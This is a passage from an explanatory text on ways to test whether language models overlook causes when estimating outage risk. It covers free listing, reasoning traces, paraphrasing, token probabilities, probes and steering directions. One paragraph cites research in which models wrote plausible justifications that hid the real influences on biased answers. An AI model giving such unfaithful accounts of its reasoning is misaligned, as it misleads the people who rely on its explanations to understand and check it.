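The simplest check is free listing. The researcher opens several hundred fresh conversations, asks in each for every possible cause of a web service outage, and counts how many lists include expired certificates. Different names for the same cause, such as "lapsed certificate" and "failed certificate renewal", must count as one item. A cause's position in the list matters too, because one that usually comes fifteenth may never come up in a quick estimate.

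A few lists are not enough. If a cause has probability *p* of appearing in each list, the chance that it is missing from all *N* lists is (1 − *p*)^*N*. A cause that appears in 5% of lists has an 8% chance of being absent from 50 of them, and one that appears in 1% has about a 60% chance. You would need about 300 lists for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer cause at least once.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, use this formula to explain why models that give valid answers can still miss most of the possibilities. They set puzzles with many correct solutions, such as finding every causal diagram that fits some experimental results. Models from 2025 and earlier often gave valid solutions but repeated the same few, and they found a smaller share of the solutions as the total number grew. If ten causes make up 99% of a model's answers when it names one cause at a time, a hundred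 answers will contain, on average, at most 11 different causes.

A model can give more varied answers when asked for a whole list at once. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested this by asking GPT-4o, an older model, to simulate random draws. With one coin toss per request, its answers were as uneven as if it had named the same side 95% of the time. With five tosses per request, the figure was 56%. A model writing a list can take its earlier entries into account. Lists therefore reveal more of a model's knowledge, but they can also contain causes the model would never have reached while estimating a probability.

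Even very long listing exercises can be incomplete. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked each of nine models, all now old, 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases. They checked the names against a medical database, merged synonyms, and estimated how many diseases each model would have named in a further 300,000 requests. They used a statistical method that can also estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many items have appeared only once or twice, many others have probably not appeared yet.

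Llama 3 70B named 1,777 of an estimated 7,564 diseases, less than a quarter, while Qwen2.5-7B had already named all of its estimated 763. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate to a hundred times as many requests, but a researcher can use the same reasoning for outages. The absence of certificates from a model's lists of causes means little if many causes appear in only one list, and much more if every cause appears in dozens.

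A model that lists expired certificates every time may still not have used them in its packed estimate, because the packed question, unlike a request for a list, doesn't call for a search for causes.

### The reasoning before an estimate

If the model reasons before it answers the packed question, its written reasoning is more direct evidence than a list of how it reached the estimate. Suppose certificates appear in 190 of 200 lists but in only 30 of 200 pieces of reasoning. The model can then supply certificates itself but seldom discusses them when it estimates the risk, as the broad sense of unawareness predicts. If the model usually mentions certificates in its reasoning but assigns them only one percentage point, the attention explanation fits better.

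This evidence is limited because the text can leave out things that influenced the answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which the structure of a prompt biased a model towards wrong answers about facts it knew, and the model could write plausible justifications for those answers. Checking whether the reasoning mentions certificates therefore can't show for certain whether they influenced the answer.

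A researcher who can edit the reasoning can test whether a mention affects the estimate by deleting the sentences about certificates, letting the model continue from the shortened text, and comparing the new estimates with the old ones. If they are the same on average, the sentences made no difference. This test can't detect an influence that the model never wrote down, and it doesn't apply to first-token probabilities, which the researcher reads before the model writes anything.

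### Facts that models store but do not recall

The unawareness explanation requires models to have information that an ordinary question does not bring out. This is common for facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it. They counted it as "known" only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without the article.

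GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between 26% and 34%. Reasoning reduced the failures to 11% or 12%. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded obscure facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

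Naming the answer helped models with questions that reverse a known fact. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there. Most models were worse at reversed questions when they had to produce the answer. When the answer appeared among multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones. An unpacked question likewise supplies the words "expired security certificate", so the model only has to recognise them as a cause.

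Part of the gap between "encoded" and "known" comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. The results also concern single facts, not probabilities. Still, they suggest that if recall failures cause unpacking effects, naming an obscure cause should raise an estimate more than naming a familiar one that the model rates as equally likely, and letting the model reason before it answers should shrink the difference.

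Gekhman and colleagues looked for stored facts inside three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then compared every correct answer with every wrong answer to the same question and checked which got the higher score. Some scores came from the model's output probabilities, and others came from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal vectors.

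The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any score based on output probabilities. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the model never gave the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe still ranked that answer above every wrong one.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced "Volvo Buses". When the researchers asked it to judge that answer, it gave a 98% probability that it was correct, but it also gave 98% to "BMW Group", which is wrong. Naming an answer apparently led Gemma to rate it as probable whether or not it was correct, so the rise for "Volvo Buses" may have little to do with Gemma recognising a possibility it had overlooked. An unpacking experiment needs a similar control,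 with a question that includes a cause that could not apply to the service.

Models can also have information that doesn't appear in a large number of samples. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models extra training that rewarded correct answers, then tested them on questions about other facts. The trained models correctly answered between 6% and 13% of the test questions whose correct answer had not appeared in 128 samples before the training. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but the untrained models could usually reach the same answers given 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training mostly made existing answers more probable.

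### Errors that another wording repairs

Rewording a question can sometimes bring out an answer without revealing any of it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) took trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. They checked that the paraphrases contained no hints.

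| Result of asking again | Usual instructions | One instruction allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one version gets the correct answer | 62% | 64% |
| No version gets it, and the model never expresses doubt | 36% | 4% |
| No version gets it, but the model sometimes expresses doubt | 2% | 32% |

Most errors were therefore not due to missing information. But for a typical repairable error, only about one paraphrase in six gave the correct answer with Gemma, and about one in eight with Llama. An experimenter who tried only one paraphrase would usually have concluded that the model didn't know the answer.

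The 36% is an upper limit on the errors from inaccessible knowledge, because more paraphrases might fix some of them. The 62% could be too high, because a model that gets many attempts will sometimes guess correctly. Kim and colleagues found that the classification becomes fairly stable at about ten paraphrases.

The same method would work for the outage question. The researcher could write ten versions of the packed question that name no cause and check whether the model mentions certificates in its reasoning for each one. If it does for some versions, the model can supply the sub-case itself, and the original wording didn't prompt it to. The unpacked question can't test this because it already mentions certificates.

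If certificates never appear, the model may have failed to recall them or may never have learned about them. Only the training data can show which, and *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of models' outputs and internal states rarely check it. The check is hardly necessary for expired certificates but could settle the question for a company's private login tool.

### A very low probability is not absence

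A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so it never gives exactly zero to any text. We therefore can't test whether a model is unaware of a cause by checking whether it gives the words for that cause a probability of zero.

The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that after "The outage was caused by", a model gives "an" a probability of 0.2, then "expired" 0.01 and "certificate" 0.5. The phrase "an expired certificate" then has a probability of 0.001. "An expired sandwich" has a much smaller probability, but it is still positive. A phrase's probability can become zero if the software discards the least likely tokens before it draws one. *HypoSpace* notes that a valid answer may then be impossible to reach, however often the researcher samples.

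A very small probability can still carry information. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 descriptions of everyday activities, each with four endings, and asked 50 people how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Kind of event | Example | People's average rating for this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Baking a cake inside an oven | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Baking a cake inside an airfryer | 45.6 |
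| Impossible | Baking a cake inside a freezer | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Baking a cake inside a sigh | 4.2 |

People's ratings did not distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. But all five neural language models that Hu and colleagues tested, from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, gave the endings lower probabilities on average at each step down the table, including the step from impossible to inconceivable. A model can therefore give a higher probability to a possibility it would almost never mention than to nonsense.

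Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) show in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that these probabilities can easily mislead. They compared sentences about unlikely events with sentences about impossible ones. For instance, an explorer could give a car a parking ticket and a brake could not, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. When the possible word was unrelated to the topic and the impossible one was related, every model they tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and larger models did no better.

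A model might give "The outage was caused by an expired certificate" a fairly high probability because "certificate" is closely related to "web service", without using any information about how often certificates expire. An idea's probability is also divided among the different ways of phrasing it, so the probability of any one phrase can understate how available the idea is.

A model's probabilities can reflect distinctions that are missing from the text it writes. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese. Invented historical events scored 2.4 times as high as real ones on a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Yet the model wrote phrases such as "I do not know" less often after unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than after familiar ones (8.3%), apparently because its training texts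 use such phrases to be polite. If a model doesn't mention certificates, its writing habits may be part of the reason.

### Looking for the sub-case inside the model

With an open model, a researcher can look for certificates in the vectors that the model computes while it processes the packed question. A probe for this purpose could work as follows:

1. The researcher writes many short reports of outages. Half describe an expired certificate without using the word, for instance by saying that browsers rejected the site's out-of-date proof of identity. The other half describe different causes.
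2. The model reads each report, and the researcher records its vector at the last position in a chosen layer.
3. The researcher trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart.
4. The classifier then scores the vector that the model computes for the packed question.

A high score would mean this vector resembles the ones from the certificate reports. But the classifier may have learned something less specific, such as the difference between security problems and hardware problems. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that much of the accuracy of earlier probes came from superficial patterns in the questions. The researcher should therefore build probes for other causes that suit a web service but that the model rarely lists. If those score equally high, the certificate probe is probably responding to the topic.

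Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it to answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its internal vectors still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

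Villuri and colleagues also found that most of this information had reached the output. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated the conclusions with a score of 0.89, but the "yes" score was higher in every case. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe improved on the output scores by only 0.008. A researcher should therefore check the first-token probabilities before concluding that a model has hidden information about certificates. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models write free answers, ten visible features of the text can predict correctness as well as a probe. This casts some doubt on how much of the gap in *Inside-Out* reflects hidden knowledge.

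To find out whether the packed estimate depended on expired certificates, the researcher has to change the model's internal state and see whether the estimate changes. The researcher could subtract the average vector for the other reports from the average for the certificate reports, which gives a direction that roughly represents expired certificates. While the model answers the packed question, the researcher then removes the part of each vector along this direction.

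We can use the weights from the residual test to predict what should happen. In that test, "no outage" had a weight of 80. An outage had a weight of 20 in the packed question, and certificates made up either none or 4 of those 20 units.

| Question | Estimate if certificates were left out | Estimate if they were included |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | 20% | 20% |
| Packed, certificates suppressed | 20% | 16.7% |
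| Certificates named | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Certificates named and suppressed | 20% | 16.7% |

The last row checks that the suppression works. If the estimate stays at 25.9% when the question names certificates, the researcher has removed the wrong thing and can't conclude anything from an unchanged packed estimate. Suppressing an unrelated direction of the same size should leave every estimate unchanged. Unlike the residual test, this experiment doesn't depend on the model understanding the words "any other cause".

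Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, did something close to the first half of this experiment. They took the sentences from *Shades of Zero*, subtracted the vectors for one kind of event from those for another, and averaged the differences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the resulting directions sorted new sentences by how possible their events were at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. This was also true of sentences with misleadingly related words, like those on which the models failed in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*.

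Lepori and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that these directions can steer the text a model writes. This shows that the directions can influence the output, but not that the model uses them without intervention. They also represent how possible an event is in general, whereas the outage experiment needs a direction for a single cause. Villuri and colleagues describe another intervention, in which Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found separate parts of a model's internal state for its knowledge and its predictions, and realigned them while the model answered multiple-choice questions. That intervention was designed to bring unused knowledge into an answer, whereas the test for certificates would take knowledge out.

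A fall in the packed estimate would be good evidence that certificates had contributed to it, provided the direction doesn't also represent something broader. Expired domain names, for example, might share much of the direction. The researcher can check by asking about expired domain names while suppressing the certificate direction.

If the estimate doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. The estimate may have left out certificates, or it may have been based on an overall failure rate that already includes them, like the commuter's average journey time. Suppressing the model's information about certificates wouldn't change that rate.
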